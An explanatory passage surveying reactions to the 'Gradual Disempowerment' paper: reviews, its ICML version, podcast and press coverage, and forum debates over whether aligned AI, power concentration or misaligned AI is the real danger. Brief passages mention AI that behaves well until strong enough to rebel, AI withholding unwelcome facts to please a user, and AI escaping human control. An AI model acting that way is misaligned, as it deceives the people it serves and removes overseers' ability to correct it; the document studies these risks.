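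Zvi Mowshowitz wrote the longest early review, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), for his newsletter about AI. It goes through the paper's six claims and then its proposed remedies, under headings that include "We Finally Have a Good Paper". Mowshowitz had been trying to make a similar case for some time "with little success", and if anything he thought the paper too mild. The review also covers Todd's estimate and Cowen's objections. Mowshowitz replied to Cowen at length and thought Cowen had answered an argument the paper doesn't make.

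Mowshowitz also posted the review on LessWrong, where one of the paper's authors commented that it was uncertain whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. The same author offered a comparison with monkeys in a threatened forest, calling it the closest simple analogy found so far and inviting readers to say where it failed. The analogy, one of the paper's best-known illustrations, came out of the debate that followed the first draft, and Duvenaud was using it by August in his interview with 80,000 Hours.

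A reader of the same review asked how to divide effort between gradual disempowerment and the danger of an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to rebel. The reply was that work on the second danger was still underfunded, and that gradual disempowerment was "much less shovel-ready as a discipline". Even someone with money and staff to spare would have had trouble knowing what to do with them, a difficulty that kept recurring.

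The paper also got some coverage in the specialist press. The Decoder, a news site about AI, called it "a new study" and described gradual disempowerment as a lesser-known existential risk. The word "study" may mislead, because the authors collected no new data and based their argument on history, economics and examples of how institutions behave. Apart from Cowen's readers, nearly everyone who saw these early reports was probably already following AI closely.

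### The conference version

In July 2025, Kulveit and colleagues published the shorter version at ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It was a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting a new technical result. Many other papers were competing for attention, and its 11 pages begin on page 81,678 of the proceedings.

The new title was *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It asserts a conclusion that the original subtitle, *Systemic Existential Risks from Incremental AI Development*, did not. But the argument itself didn't become more certain. The abstract still says that the process "could lead to" an irreversible loss of influence, and still calls for research into how to prevent it.

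Most of the July abstract is the same as January's. Kulveit and colleagues reworded the claim about AI amplifying existing problems. They also changed what they said institutions are implicitly aligned with, from "human interests" to "human preferences". What people prefer may not be in their interest. Someone who stays up until two in the morning watching clickbait, for example, is getting what they prefer, at least at that moment.

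"Preferences" fits the paper's definition of alignment better than "interests", because that definition is about satisfying what humans want. It also makes the argument about culture harder to make, since the worry there is partly that people will want things that harm them. The choice of word doesn't seem settled. The lay summary on the conference page is the January summary, which still says "human interests", so a visitor sees both versions a few lines apart.

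Acceptance at ICML gave the paper a standing with machine learning researchers that a forum post doesn't have, but reviewers can accept a position paper because it would start a useful discussion, even if they don't think it is right. Readers who already knew the January version mostly gained a more respectable version to cite.

Some of the paper's authors were also trying to turn its argument into a research programme. Duvenaud helped organise the workshop, Douglas published a list of research projects for other people to take on, and some authors mentored projects through the MATS training programme.

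### 80,000 Hours takes up the subject

80,000 Hours interviewed Duvenaud on 21 August 2025 and released the interview as a video, a podcast and a transcript. It covered the argument at much greater length than the earlier summaries had, and Wiblin raised objections throughout.

Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. This figure includes disasters other than gradual disempowerment, though it is easy to misquote as the probability of gradual disempowerment alone. He said the most likely future is one where people get some way along the path the paper describes and then fail at alignment, or lose control in a much faster takeover. Much of the 70–80% may therefore come from dangers that AI safety researchers were already working on.

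The episode's introduction makes the argument sound more certain than the authors did. It describes the paper as arguing that AI able to do all human work "inevitably leads to" gradual disempowerment, whereas the authors wrote of a "substantial risk" in their January summary. The introduction also opens with the idea that democracy might be a brief historical blip, which is a more striking opening than coffee markets or the spread of ideas. Listeners who stopped there would have come away with a prediction about democracy, although the state is only one of the three systems in the paper.

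Duvenaud was more cautious about what people should work on. He had worked at Anthropic on the standard problem of AI systems escaping control, and he said research on it was still "massively underinvested in". He thought aligning a whole civilisation was even more underinvested in relative to its importance, but also far harder to make progress on. In one sense he didn't think it was neglected, since nobody is against better institutions. He thought the neglected work was designing institutions with AI as a new tool, on the assumption that failure could mean losing everything and not just getting slightly worse government.

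80,000 Hours also includes a written profile of gradual disempowerment in its series on the world's most pressing problems. Inclusion in the series can affect what readers study or where they apply for jobs. As the profile stood in April 2026, 80,000 Hours credited Kulveit and his co-authors with the idea and restated their six claims in plainer language. But it marked the profile "exploratory" and said it felt very uncertain about how likely the various scenarios were.

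The profile describes how people might hand over control without meaning to. At first, a financial firm makes money because its AI trades better than its rivals' human traders, and politicians with AI advisers win elections. They feel successful, not disempowered, so their competitors copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price plummets because the AI had a far better strategy. Government officials find that they don't understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. Signs that the systems are pursuing the wrong things may appear only after all this has happened.

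This partly meets the LessWrong commenter's request for a concrete story. It explains why each person would choose to hand over a little more control, which is often the hardest part to picture. But it barely covers the step the commenter doubted most, where even the shareholders stop benefiting. In the story, the board gives in to its AI because the shareholders would lose money otherwise, and up to that point the company is still working for its owners.

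The profile gives several reasons to doubt that people should prioritize the problem. If people avoid the other dangers, advanced AI might help them solve it. The harm might be real but fall short of an existential catastrophe, or a future without human control might turn out to be nearly as good as one with it. There may also be no good solutions, in which case working on the problem wouldn't help much even if it is as serious as the authors think.

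For people who want to help anyway, 80,000 Hours mostly recommends research to understand the problem better. It says backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science may be particularly relevant, in addition to machine learning. It suggests four organisations where such research might be possible: Kulveit's group in Prague, Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours discloses in a footnote that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. Four is a small number for a problem that could be existential, but it is more than existed for this purpose when the paper came out, if only because the problem now had a name.

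The paper comes first in the profile's reading list, followed by several earlier works that raised related worries, including Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* and a taxonomy of AI risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. A newcomer who follows the list in order will therefore read the older works as background to the paper.

### Later replies and a study of chatbot users

People on the forums kept writing about the paper after the first threads went quiet. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* praises the paper's point about culture, that ideas have had to keep people economically productive for the ideas themselves to survive, but treats the overall scenario mainly as a useful way of looking at power concentration. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* is more sympathetic, and cites the paper and Christiano's essay to support its own argument about how people come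 to depend on AI in ways that are hard to undo. By this stage, writers could treat the scenario as a known position and argue about its details.

A year to the day after the paper appeared, the AI company Anthropic published a related study, *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026). It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models to find out how often the AI undermined users' own judgement about what to believe, value and do. The researchers concluded that the potential for this "appears to be increasing".

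Anthropic's study also uses the word "disempowerment", but it is about individuals, while "Gradual Disempowerment" is mostly about institutions. Suppose a woman lets a chatbot decide how she should handle a quarrel with her sister. She may have given up some of her own judgement, but her employer still needs her work and the government still needs her taxes, so both still have a reason to treat her well. Suppose instead that she uses AI wisely and thinks for herself, but loses her job because an AI does it more cheaply. Anthropic would find nothing wrong with her conversations, but she would have lost the bargaining power that concerns Kulveit and his co-authors.

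The two could still be connected, because people who let AI form their opinions may find it harder to notice that they are losing influence, or to organise against it. But counting conversations can't establish that link or show whether companies and governments are becoming less dependent on people.

### The press in October 2026

The scenario reached a national American news audience on 19 October 2026, almost 21 months after the paper's release. Shaun Raviv's article for CBS News, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), begins with the AI assistants that Meta, Google and OpenAI had been releasing. In its summary line, researchers say the time to prepare is now. One of them calls gradual disempowerment "a civilization-scale problem".

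The headline suggests that CBS didn't expect its readers to know about the idea. This is weak evidence, because "you've never heard of" is a common way to get people to click, but editors probably wouldn't have used the phrase if they had thought the subject was already familiar. By then the paper had a conference version, a long podcast interview and a career guide recommending it, but none of this seems to have made it well known outside the circles that follow AI.

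Outside money helped pay for the reporting. Raviv is a fellow of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports news coverage of AI. CBS News first ran the article with a video about AI extinction and the need for oversight. By the following evening, it had replaced this with a video about the "often-neglected" scenario the article described.

Two smaller outlets published articles within about a day of the CBS report. The more careful one, EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), says that the paper describes a possible future and gives "no probability or timetable". It also mentions the paper's example of the tobacco industry, which other coverage tends to leave out. The industry's money gave it influence over politics and culture as well as the cigarette market.

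EconoTimes then compares the scenario with evidence from workplaces. In April 2026, a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on more than 20 companies in four groups of industries. Where these companies used AI, workers spent more time supervising automated systems and less time operating processes by hand, but the skills they needed did not change consistently. EconoTimes calls this evidence "narrower" than the paper's claims, which is fair. Workers who supervise machines still have a job, and the employer still depends on them, perhaps more than before if few others know how the system works.

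The article also cites an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that casts some doubt on how long this would last. They argue that people may stop paying attention when an AI agent keeps asking for their approval, and that long periods of automation may erode the skills supervision requires. If so, a company could keep its human supervisors and get less and less from them, which would also weaken the human oversight that Kulveit and his co-authors recommend.

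The other follow-up, Landymore's (2026) *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* for the technology site Futurism, relies heavily on CBS's reporting. Landymore quotes Jay Chooi, who heads a company that evaluates the role of robots in workplaces. Chooi had told CBS that gradual disempowerment was at "the very top of my list", and that many people feel powerless because solving it would take an effort from the whole of society. Landymore also quotes the paper on the point that gradual disempowerment does not require a deliberate power grab by AI systems.

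But most of his examples are of people who have stopped thinking for themselves. Students let ChatGPT do their homework, workers whose colleagues call them "meat proxies" pass everything on to an AI, and hikers get stranded on a dangerous mountain after following an AI's plan. He calls the replacement of human workers "a more extreme imagining" of the scenario, but in the paper it is much closer to the main idea. A reader who knew only the Futurism article could reasonably conclude that the solution is to use chatbots less, which might be good advice but wouldn't stop competing companies from automating jobs.

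Some newsletter writers used the phrase without explaining it. On 12 November 2026, Gabe and Shimi (2026) wrote in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that AI "seems bound to lead to" gradual disempowerment or full human extinction, and linked the term to the paper's website. Their essay is about why societies struggle to absorb new technologies, and they mention the scenario only as an example, alongside social media and junk food. They evidently expected readers to know the term or follow the link. Like the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, "bound to" is a much stronger claim than anything in the summary they linked to.

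## The view that aligned AI would prevent the problem

In the LessWrong thread announcing the paper, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the best-known case against its main claim. He argued that if each AI system did what its user wanted, people would use those systems to avoid losing control. He assumed that developers had solved single-single alignment, so that one AI reliably does what one person intends, and had done so with little "alignment tax", the extra cost or delay of making an AI system aligned. If an aligned model took two years longer to build, its owner might lose to a less careful competitor in the meantime.

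In a short first comment, Greenblatt pointed to replies that Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy had already given to a similar claim, and admitted that he hadn't read the paper in detail. He gave most of his reasoning later, when he answered the authors.

### Advice and self-interest

Greenblatt expected people to ask AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or a government. If the answer was that no human would end up in control, they would choose another way. A board thinking of handing a company over to an AI could ask whether shareholders could still replace that AI in ten years. The AI answering would only have to be honest and competent. Greenblatt was very sceptical that people would solve alignment and then never ask.

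He also thought that powerful people would act on a warning out of self-interest. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their positions and would vote accordingly, whether or not they care about humanity, and they wouldn't have to cooperate with their rivals to do so. He could imagine some powerful people deluding the public, but not a case where "very powerful people don't ask for advice at all" before their own organisations had deluded them.

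Krueger answered that the world is already full of corruption, coercion and failed cooperation, and that he expected AI to make these worse. Greenblatt accepted that these problems waste resources, but said they mostly move power from some people to others. He didn't see why they would move it to something that isn't a person.

For everyone else, Greenblatt relied on AI representatives. A person with no time to read a 900-page bill could have an AI read it, point out the clause that weakens her vote and suggest a response. He thought things could turn out acceptably, even without special coordination, if everyone had a vastly superhuman representative loyal to them. He said it would be even better for people to let such an AI make all the decisions for them.

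His claim depended on people being physically safe from weapons that are easier to use than to defend against, such as engineered diseases. He was optimistic that they would be safe within a year or two of getting wildly superhuman AI. He also expected competition to do serious damage. Industrial growth might destroy most of the biosphere, and wealth might be extremely unequal. He claimed only that some humans would still be in control, which could be true even if life were miserable for most people.

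Krueger called it "a bit sad" that readers had so welcomed Greenblatt's first comment, which in Krueger's view offered opinions without arguments from someone who hadn't read the paper closely. Duvenaud disagreed with his co-author. He said that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper didn't directly address, and that the discussion had been valuable to him. Greenblatt agreed with Krueger and downvoted his own comment.

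Duvenaud's concession is the more important part of this exchange. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose control even if AI systems obey their operators, so what the operators would do with obedient AI matters to its argument.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Greenblatt's optimism rests partly on an idea from Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win in symmetrical games where an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

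In Christiano's looser version, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources that are useful for many goals, such as money or computers, so people can accumulate it before they decide what they want the future to look like.

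Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group could do whatever the AI does. On average, people would keep 99% of the influence. They could probably do better by cooperating to shut the AI down. But the groups need aligned AI of their own, because otherwise the unaligned AI will out-think them and they won't be able to copy what it does.

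Christiano knew of exceptions. People want many things besides influence over the distant future, while an AI might want only that influence. If people hold 99 units of resources and spend only a tenth of them on shaping the future, they spend 9.9 units. An AI that holds one unit and spends all of it then has about 9% of the influence from 1% of the resources. It might also be more ruthless, or more willing to accept losses now to protect its position later. Christiano considered this a one-time advantage, and thought the majority might take some of it back, for example by taxing savers.

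In the comments, Christiano added that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". This is fairly close to what the 2025 paper describes, although he presented it as a gap to close and not as the likely outcome.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, wasn't sure that the losses would happen only once. He also argued that an AI that respects its user's wishes will respect the user's mistakes too, and a rival AI can exploit them. For example, a user who doesn't understand a subtle strategy can't copy it. Christiano replied that an instruction could be as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Wei Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier descriptions of safe AI involved much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes when arguing that the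 AI would be safe and broad ones when arguing that it would be competitive.

Christiano answered that he meant what people would want on reflection, as judged with help from even smarter AI. Several readers still found this confusing, and one listed six ways in which a preference could be "short-term". So the assumption was already in dispute more than five years before the paper appeared. Greenblatt knew of objections to it, but thought none of the problems they raised would be existential once everyone had a superintelligent representative.

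### Seeing the trap in advance

Duvenaud granted that solving alignment might be enough. As he restated the objection, an AI truly aligned with someone would find a way to help them avoid multipolar traps, where each competitor gains from a step that leaves all of them worse off when they all take it. He thought its ability to do so depends mainly on how hard it is to coordinate. People may be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard they might "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

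For example, suppose two rival airlines both have loyal AI advisers that warn the owners they will lose control within ten years if they replace all human managers. If only one airline heeds the warning, the other saves money this year, and the first may go bankrupt before the ten years are up. The advice is correct, but it only helps if something forces both airlines to follow it. Duvenaud also pointed out that competition happens at many levels. The two airlines might reach an agreement and then lose to a foreign carrier, or their governments might refuse to enforce it for fear of falling behind.

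He was still making this argument in August 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that he didn't particularly fear any one party taking power, because competition would force whichever party won to disempower the population. He also asked how kings who once owned everything and had absolute power became figureheads with very little freedom to act. Kings had advisers who wanted to keep them in power, so the example shows that owners can lose control despite wanting to keep it. But the power kings lost went to other people, so the example doesn't show that humans as a whole can lose control in the same way.

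Greenblatt replied that his argument didn't depend on coordination, because he expected individuals who look after their own power to succeed in keeping it. He acknowledged that the argument was far from airtight. He wanted the authors to give a reason to think that competition would waste a large fraction of all human resources in the long run, not just some.

### Whose AI it would be

Kulveit objected that Greenblatt was picturing the wrong kind of AI, because companies and governments, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI systems. Kulveit thinks these institutions try to preserve themselves and are much less aligned with people than they seem. AI that served them faithfully could leave people with less and less influence, and the institutions might hold on to power for longer than people do.

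Kulveit thought Greenblatt overestimated how much control leaders already have. In his experience, chief executives and prime ministers are often "constrained by and serving institutional superagents". A leader gets money, status and some power, and in return does what the institution needs. Most of this bargain is unconscious, so the leader sincerely believes in the result. An AI adviser may not help much, because a minister who already sees the ministry's interests as her own won't ask how to escape from them.

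Greenblatt wrote that "we" would ask AIs for advice, and Kulveit asked who "we" were. He imagined someone asking a polite, well-behaved AI whether society was on a path to gradual disempowerment. In his example, the AI says yes, and that avoiding it would require massive reform of the government. But it offers mental health advice instead of explaining how to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching.

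The joke depends on an AI that is honest with its user but loyal to someone else. Kulveit doubted that existing systems were aligned to individual people at all, and he had the impression that nobody was seriously trying to make them so. In the introduction to his podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) worried that documents such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, were not shaping future AIs "to truly be my personal advocates and guardian angels".

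Duvenaud gave a more serious example, in which a government deploys a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first, others want domestic interests first, and the instructions end up as a muddled mixture. Factions keep competing to edit them. The AI settles into promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised. Greenblatt agreed that aligning AI to a target this far from humanity's interests could cause an existential problem. He also agreed that it would be dangerous to align every AI as closely as possible to, say, the mission of a non-profit.

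Both sides think that AI loyal to individuals would help a great deal and that AI loyal only to institutions could be disastrous. Greenblatt expects the leaders of those institutions to notice if AI isn't loyal to them and insist on AI that is, but Kulveit thinks that by then the institutions will have shaped both the AI and the leaders.

People whose work has lost its value may also be unable to pay for the computing that personal representatives need. Critics of the proposal asked what would happen if each citizen had one modest model while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a stronger one. The government's models might persuade the citizen's. A government could also impose the reasonable-sounding requirement that every representative put the law above its user's instructions, and then change the law.

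The strategy-stealing assumption only suggests that people can keep roughly the share they start with, so someone who starts with almost nothing could have a perfectly loyal AI and still end up with almost nothing.

### What people would ask for

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued both sides in the thread. On the optimistic side, he agreed with Greenblatt that people don't want bad things to happen, so they will ask what is coming and what they can do about it, and the AI may suggest new ways of cooperating. On the pessimistic side, he appealed to what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that if people lack wisdom, an AI that satisfies their preferences won't create it.

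Suppose a politician asks an AI to help her write a speech defending a pension scheme. The AI can tell that the scheme will run out of money in 30 years, but she has made clear that she doesn't want to hear doubts. If the AI helps with the speech and doesn't mention the shortfall, it is following her preferences. Byrnes gave similar examples of things people want, such as not causing trouble, keeping their religion or other beliefs, or not thinking too hard about certain subjects.

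He thought Christiano was mistaken on this point, because Christiano seemed to treat a bad outcome for the user as proof that the AI hadn't really been aligned. People's wishes conflict, especially when something pleasant now causes trouble later, so an AI can follow someone's preferences as well as anything could and that person can still end up miserable or dead. The AI also affects which preference the user acts on. If a choice has a good and a bad consequence, the user's decision may depend on which one the AI mentions first.

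Developers could respond by training AI to give more weight to what people would want after careful thought. Byrnes favoured this, but the wisdom would then come from the developers. The people deciding whether to buy such an AI would not yet be wise, and many might prefer one that agreed with them. The wiser AI would also be designed to change its users by making them wiser, so the developers might have to get it right the first time. Byrnes left the argument unresolved.

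One commenter tried to answer him with the strategy-stealing assumption, and argued that people who listen to good advice will keep their influence while those who ignore it lose theirs. Even if only 1% of people listened, human control over the future would shrink by a factor of 100 and then stabilize. The 1% could also help others get better at listening.

Byrnes replied that some problems need nearly everyone to act wisely. If half the relevant leaders let their AIs negotiate a treaty to end a dangerous race and the other half think that is stupid, the race continues. He gave another example from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when US rules held back testing. If half the officials had asked an AI how to allow testing, and the other half had asked how to follow the rules exactly and avoid embarrassment, testing might still have been illegal.

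The reply is convincing for treaties, but less so for property. Someone whose AI invests their savings sensibly doesn't need their neighbours to do the same. How much Byrnes's argument weakens Greenblatt's therefore depends on how much of what people need to protect is shared rather than private.

Kulveit had similar worries about AI working out what people "really" want from their conflicting wishes. He thought this process could arrive at almost any answer, but he admitted that existing AIs already do a lot of it and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane.

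### Krueger's two-team model

Krueger reduced the disagreement to a contest between two teams, each made up of humans and AIs. Only one team insists on keeping its humans in charge. This rules out some useful moves, so the other team has an advantage and will tend to win. The winning team's humans are then no longer in charge, although no AI has disobeyed anyone. Krueger considers this the basic dynamic of gradual disempowerment.

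He also argued that the advantage could be large. Once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that spends hours or weeks on a real one would be committing "organizational suicide". Leaders who feel powerful while they hand over more and more decisions would do better than leaders who hold back. Greenblatt replied that he had never expected people to approve every decision, and that they could let AI run things and still occasionally ask it whether they were about to lose control.

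Greenblatt revised the model by adding numbers. Suppose the careful team's lead is equally likely to be anything from minus three months (three months behind) to plus three months. If neither team delays, each has a one-in-two chance of winning. If the careful team stops for one month to work on safety, it wins only if it was more than one month ahead, so its chance falls to one in three.

The safety work might also fail. Greenblatt gave it a 50% chance of either solving alignment or producing AIs that actively try to keep humans in power and improve their own alignment. Much of this chance came from relying on an AI of doubtful trustworthiness, because the team is in a huge rush. If the winner takes everything, the careful team ends up both winning and safe with a probability of

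2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6.

This is a third of the 1/2 it started with, so the penalty for being careful is severe. But Greenblatt didn't think the example showed gradual disempowerment. He thought things went wrong because the careful team failed to align its AI and the other team didn't care at all about keeping control.

His numbers can be separated to see how much each problem contributes. If the delay is *d* months, with *d* between 0 and 3, and the safety work succeeds with probability *p*, the careful team's chance is *p*(3 − *d*)/6:

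| Delay for safety | Safety work always succeeds | Safety work succeeds half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 25% |
| 1 month | 33% | 17% |
| 2 months | 17% | 8% |
| 3 months | 0% | 0% |

A one-month delay on its own reduces the careful team's chance from 50% to 33%, and unreliable safety work then halves it to 17%. Failed alignment therefore reduces the chance proportionally more than lost time does, which supports Greenblatt's interpretation. But in the middle column, where alignment always succeeds, the careful team's chance still drops with each month of delay and falls to zero at three months. This supports Krueger's view, at least if keeping humans in charge is a large disadvantage compared with the gap between competitors.

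Both versions are much simpler than the real world. In each, one team wins and the other disappears, whereas companies and countries that come second usually survive and keep something. As Greenblatt originally argued, a careless team might also hesitate if its own AI told it what would happen. If both teams then stopped for a month, neither would gain an advantage.

### Whether the tax is paid once or for ever

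Greenblatt called the loss in his model a "one time hair cut". In his view, the careful team takes a risk during a short, dangerous period. If it succeeds, its AIs will want to keep humans in power and will try to make sure their successors want the same. They might fail, but humans don't have to keep giving something up to keep the AIs loyal.

Krueger's model suggests that keeping human control is a recurring disadvantage, because each time the teams compete, the one that gives up a little more control does a little better. Duvenaud's point that competition happens at many levels also suggests this, since an agreement among companies would leave governments under the same pressure.

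Whether a disadvantage is temporary or permanent matters more than its size. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* starts from the observation that humanity now has all the power and would have to lose all of it for the worst to happen, and compares this to investing. An investor who loses some money once can still earn the same returns as everyone else afterward, but one whose returns are always lower will end up with a share of total wealth close to zero.

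For example, suppose two groups have equal wealth, and both grow by 10% a year. If one loses a tenth of its wealth on the first day, its share falls from 50% to about 47% and stays there. Suppose instead that it loses nothing but grows by only 9% a year, because it insists on keeping people involved. Its share falls to about 29% after 100 years and about 1% after 500. If AI made the whole economy double every year and the slower group lagged in the same proportion, the fall to 1% would take about 70 years.

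The careful team's odds in Greenblatt's race fall in the same way if it has to win repeatedly. Under his numbers, its chance of winning three independent races in a row would be 1/216, compared with 1/8 for a team that only needed to be ahead each time. He would presumably object that a team with loyal superhuman AI doesn't have to race again. The dispute therefore depends on whether there is a point after which keeping AI loyal no longer puts a team at a disadvantage.

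Aligned AI might not prevent the problem. Even if an AI is loyal, its owner has to be able to tell, and checking each new generation of AI could slow the owner down relative to a competitor who doesn't check. People may also want to understand the most important decisions themselves, which would slow them down for as long as they insisted on it. Someone who trusts their AI completely and lets it act alone would avoid both delays, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify that much trust without a lot of checking first.

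One reader, trying to explain Kulveit's side in the thread, thought the disagreement was about how alignment will happen. Greenblatt seems to expect a point when AI becomes aligned enough to take over the remaining work. In the other view, alignment improves gradually, and people have to stay involved for decades at least. An AI could look perfectly aligned for years before its faults appeared. Companies might also build AI that is superhuman at profitable tasks but poor at the kind of open-ended problem the paper describes. Another commenter replied that gradual progress can still be fast, so going from weak to very reliable alignment might take only months or years.

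The speed of AI progress also matters for the two-team model. In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt said his median expectation is four or five years' worth of progress in a single year once AI matches the top human experts at AI research. At that rate, a careful team that stopped for one month would fall behind by what was previously four or five months of progress. But the dangerous period would also be shorter, which fits his view that the careful side has to accept a setback only once.

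### Kulveit's follow-up

Kulveit published *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, an essay about how people responded to the argument, on 2 February 2025, three days after the launch posts. He based it on a year and a half of conversations and said his co-authors hadn't agreed to it. He was puzzled that thoughtful people who could discuss other AI risks kept avoiding this one.

Kulveit took the phrase "shell game" from *Shell games*, an earlier post by the LessWrong user TsviBT about alignment plans in which the hard part always turns out to be somewhere else. When Kulveit pointed out that automation might reduce people's economic power, others often told him that the state would handle redistribution. When he explained why the state might become less responsive too, they said that culture and democracy would prevent that. Each answer is reasonable by itself. He found this pattern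 particularly common among people who specialize in one of these systems. Their theories explain that system well but usually start from assumptions that may not hold if several systems fail together.

Kulveit used "the flinch" to mean a change of subject. Someone agrees that AI could make human labour less valuable, then wants to discuss whether machines will ever give good massages. Others say the paper is just an older story, such as Christiano's account of AI systems that seek influence. Kulveit wrote that the top comment on the launch thread was "a bit like that", though he didn't treat it as his main evidence.

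In the essay, Kulveit also responds to those who want to leave the problem to future AI. He admitted that it might be just another problem that better thinking can solve, but he asked how someone would come to have a superhuman AI aligned to them personally. If things continue as they are, a powerful company or government will have built it, and weaker AI will already have changed that institution's goals and how much it needs people. Private individuals would have to gain a lot of power that institutions now hold before one of them could control such a system.

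Kulveit suspected that incentives played a part. AI companies planned to succeed through technical work, and it was unclear whether that work gave them much influence over the economy or the state. Researchers had built careers on other risks, and he guessed that fewer than ten economists took gradual disempowerment seriously. He admitted that he didn't know what was really going on.

One alignment researcher partly confirmed this in the comments. The researcher hadn't read the paper but had been thinking about similar arguments for months and couldn't refute them. They had many ideas about technical alignment and none about this problem, which gave them "an impulse to dismiss away" the concern. They still planned to continue with technical alignment because that work was going well.

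Other commenters on the essay had simpler explanations for why people hadn't engaged with the argument. One told Kulveit to stop psychoanalysing people, since most of them heard a short summary, thought it was wrong and didn't trust him enough to read further. Kulveit said that the introduction took no more than ten minutes to read. Another reader, who knew the authors and the related work, had spent 20 to 30 minutes on the paper and still found it hard to follow. These ordinary reasons make a theory about flinching unnecessary. The essay's question about who would own the aligned AI is more useful, and Greenblatt's side still had to answer it.

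Readers commenting on the essay disagreed about what counts as humans keeping control. One couldn't see how alignment could be solved and all humans still lose control. Another conceded that a few might keep it, but imagined a universe full of AI workers with about five people who are permanently high and one who became obsessed with growth in order to win the race for the first AI. This reader wrote that competition tends to destroy whatever someone wanted to win it for. The first reader thought those six people would still broadly be in control. If so, the outcome would be consistent with Greenblatt's claim, though hardly anyone would want it.

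### Where the two sides stood later

Within days of the paper's release, Duvenaud called gradual disempowerment "perhaps a subset or extension of the alignment problem". He credited Greenblatt and others with the point that AIs aligned to a person or organisation would eventually start working on the problem on their behalf. This is a real concession, but it leaves open whether the AIs would start early enough or be able to coordinate.

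Greenblatt also came to see the subject as worth practical work. Around the end of May 2025 he published *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*. The "intelligence curse" is another name for the worry that most people will lose power because their labour is no longer valuable. He still doubted that this would kill huge numbers of people or disempower everyone, and he thought the usual proposals were poorly chosen. He preferred more targeted measures, including rules requiring AI companies to let others customise their models. He also wanted personal AI representatives that could manage someone's wealth, advise them on politics and protect their rights as a voter or shareholder. He argued that if companies released models often and openly, the public would learn sooner what was coming and could negotiate while it still had bargaining power.

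These proposals partly answer Kulveit's objection. In January, Greenblatt had mostly assumed that people would have AI that was loyal to them, and by May he was proposing policies to make that happen. If people need new rules to get such AI, then solving technical alignment isn't enough by itself.

He also remained unconvinced by other parts of the authors' programme. In a comment under Douglas's list, *Gradual disempowerment concrete research projects*, he questioned building AI that complements people instead of replacing them. He argued that full automation would presumably follow quickly anyway, so the best result would be a short delay or a temporary increase in what people could do. More capable human-AI teams might even speed up AI research, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

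## The view that the real danger is power concentration or misaligned AI

Greenblatt doubted that people with loyal AI advisers would let control slip away. Other critics accept the paper's claim that most people could lose their influence once companies and governments stop needing them, but they expect that influence to go to either a few powerful humans or AI systems with the wrong goals.

Suppose AI runs every company in a country and 1,000 people own all the shares. The other citizens have no work, no savings and no way to pressure the government. This is power concentration, in which a few humans hold nearly all influence. It is a disaster for everyone else, but the owners could still dismiss an AI manager or decide to share their wealth. Now suppose the owners still receive dividends but can't dismiss anyone, because they no longer understand the companies and any company that waits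 for their decisions goes bankrupt. Then no human is in control. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), a project that four of the *Gradual Disempowerment* authors mentored, also treats these as separate outcomes. The critics think the first is quite likely but doubt that it would turn into the second.

### Roger's three conditions

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher and early commenter, asked for one concrete story that was plausible at every step. Under the launch post by Kulveit and colleagues, he wrote that the dynamics they described would probably produce "a scary power concentration". He hoped for a follow-up paper on that argument, which he considered more robust.

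Roger named three conditions under which leaders should be able to stay in power. The first is that AIs don't lie egregiously, so leaders can find out what their organisations are doing. The second is that AIs have no strong rights, especially to property, so whatever they earn still belongs to some human. The third is that there is no global hot war, which could force leaders to hand everything to AIs to avoid destruction.

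These conditions are much weaker than the ones Greenblatt's argument required. An AI can keep honest accounts without being a wise or devoted adviser. The condition about rights may be the hardest to maintain, since the paper predicts that people will grow fond of AI systems and sympathise with their claims. A government could then grant AIs property because voters wanted it to, even if no AI had lied and there had been no war.

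Douglas replied to Roger point by point. He admitted that he cared about gradual disempowerment partly because it makes a takeover more likely, which brought their positions closer together. If gradual disempowerment matters mainly for that reason, it still deserves attention, but the eventual catastrophe is the one AI safety researchers already feared.

### Who receives the income when wages disappear

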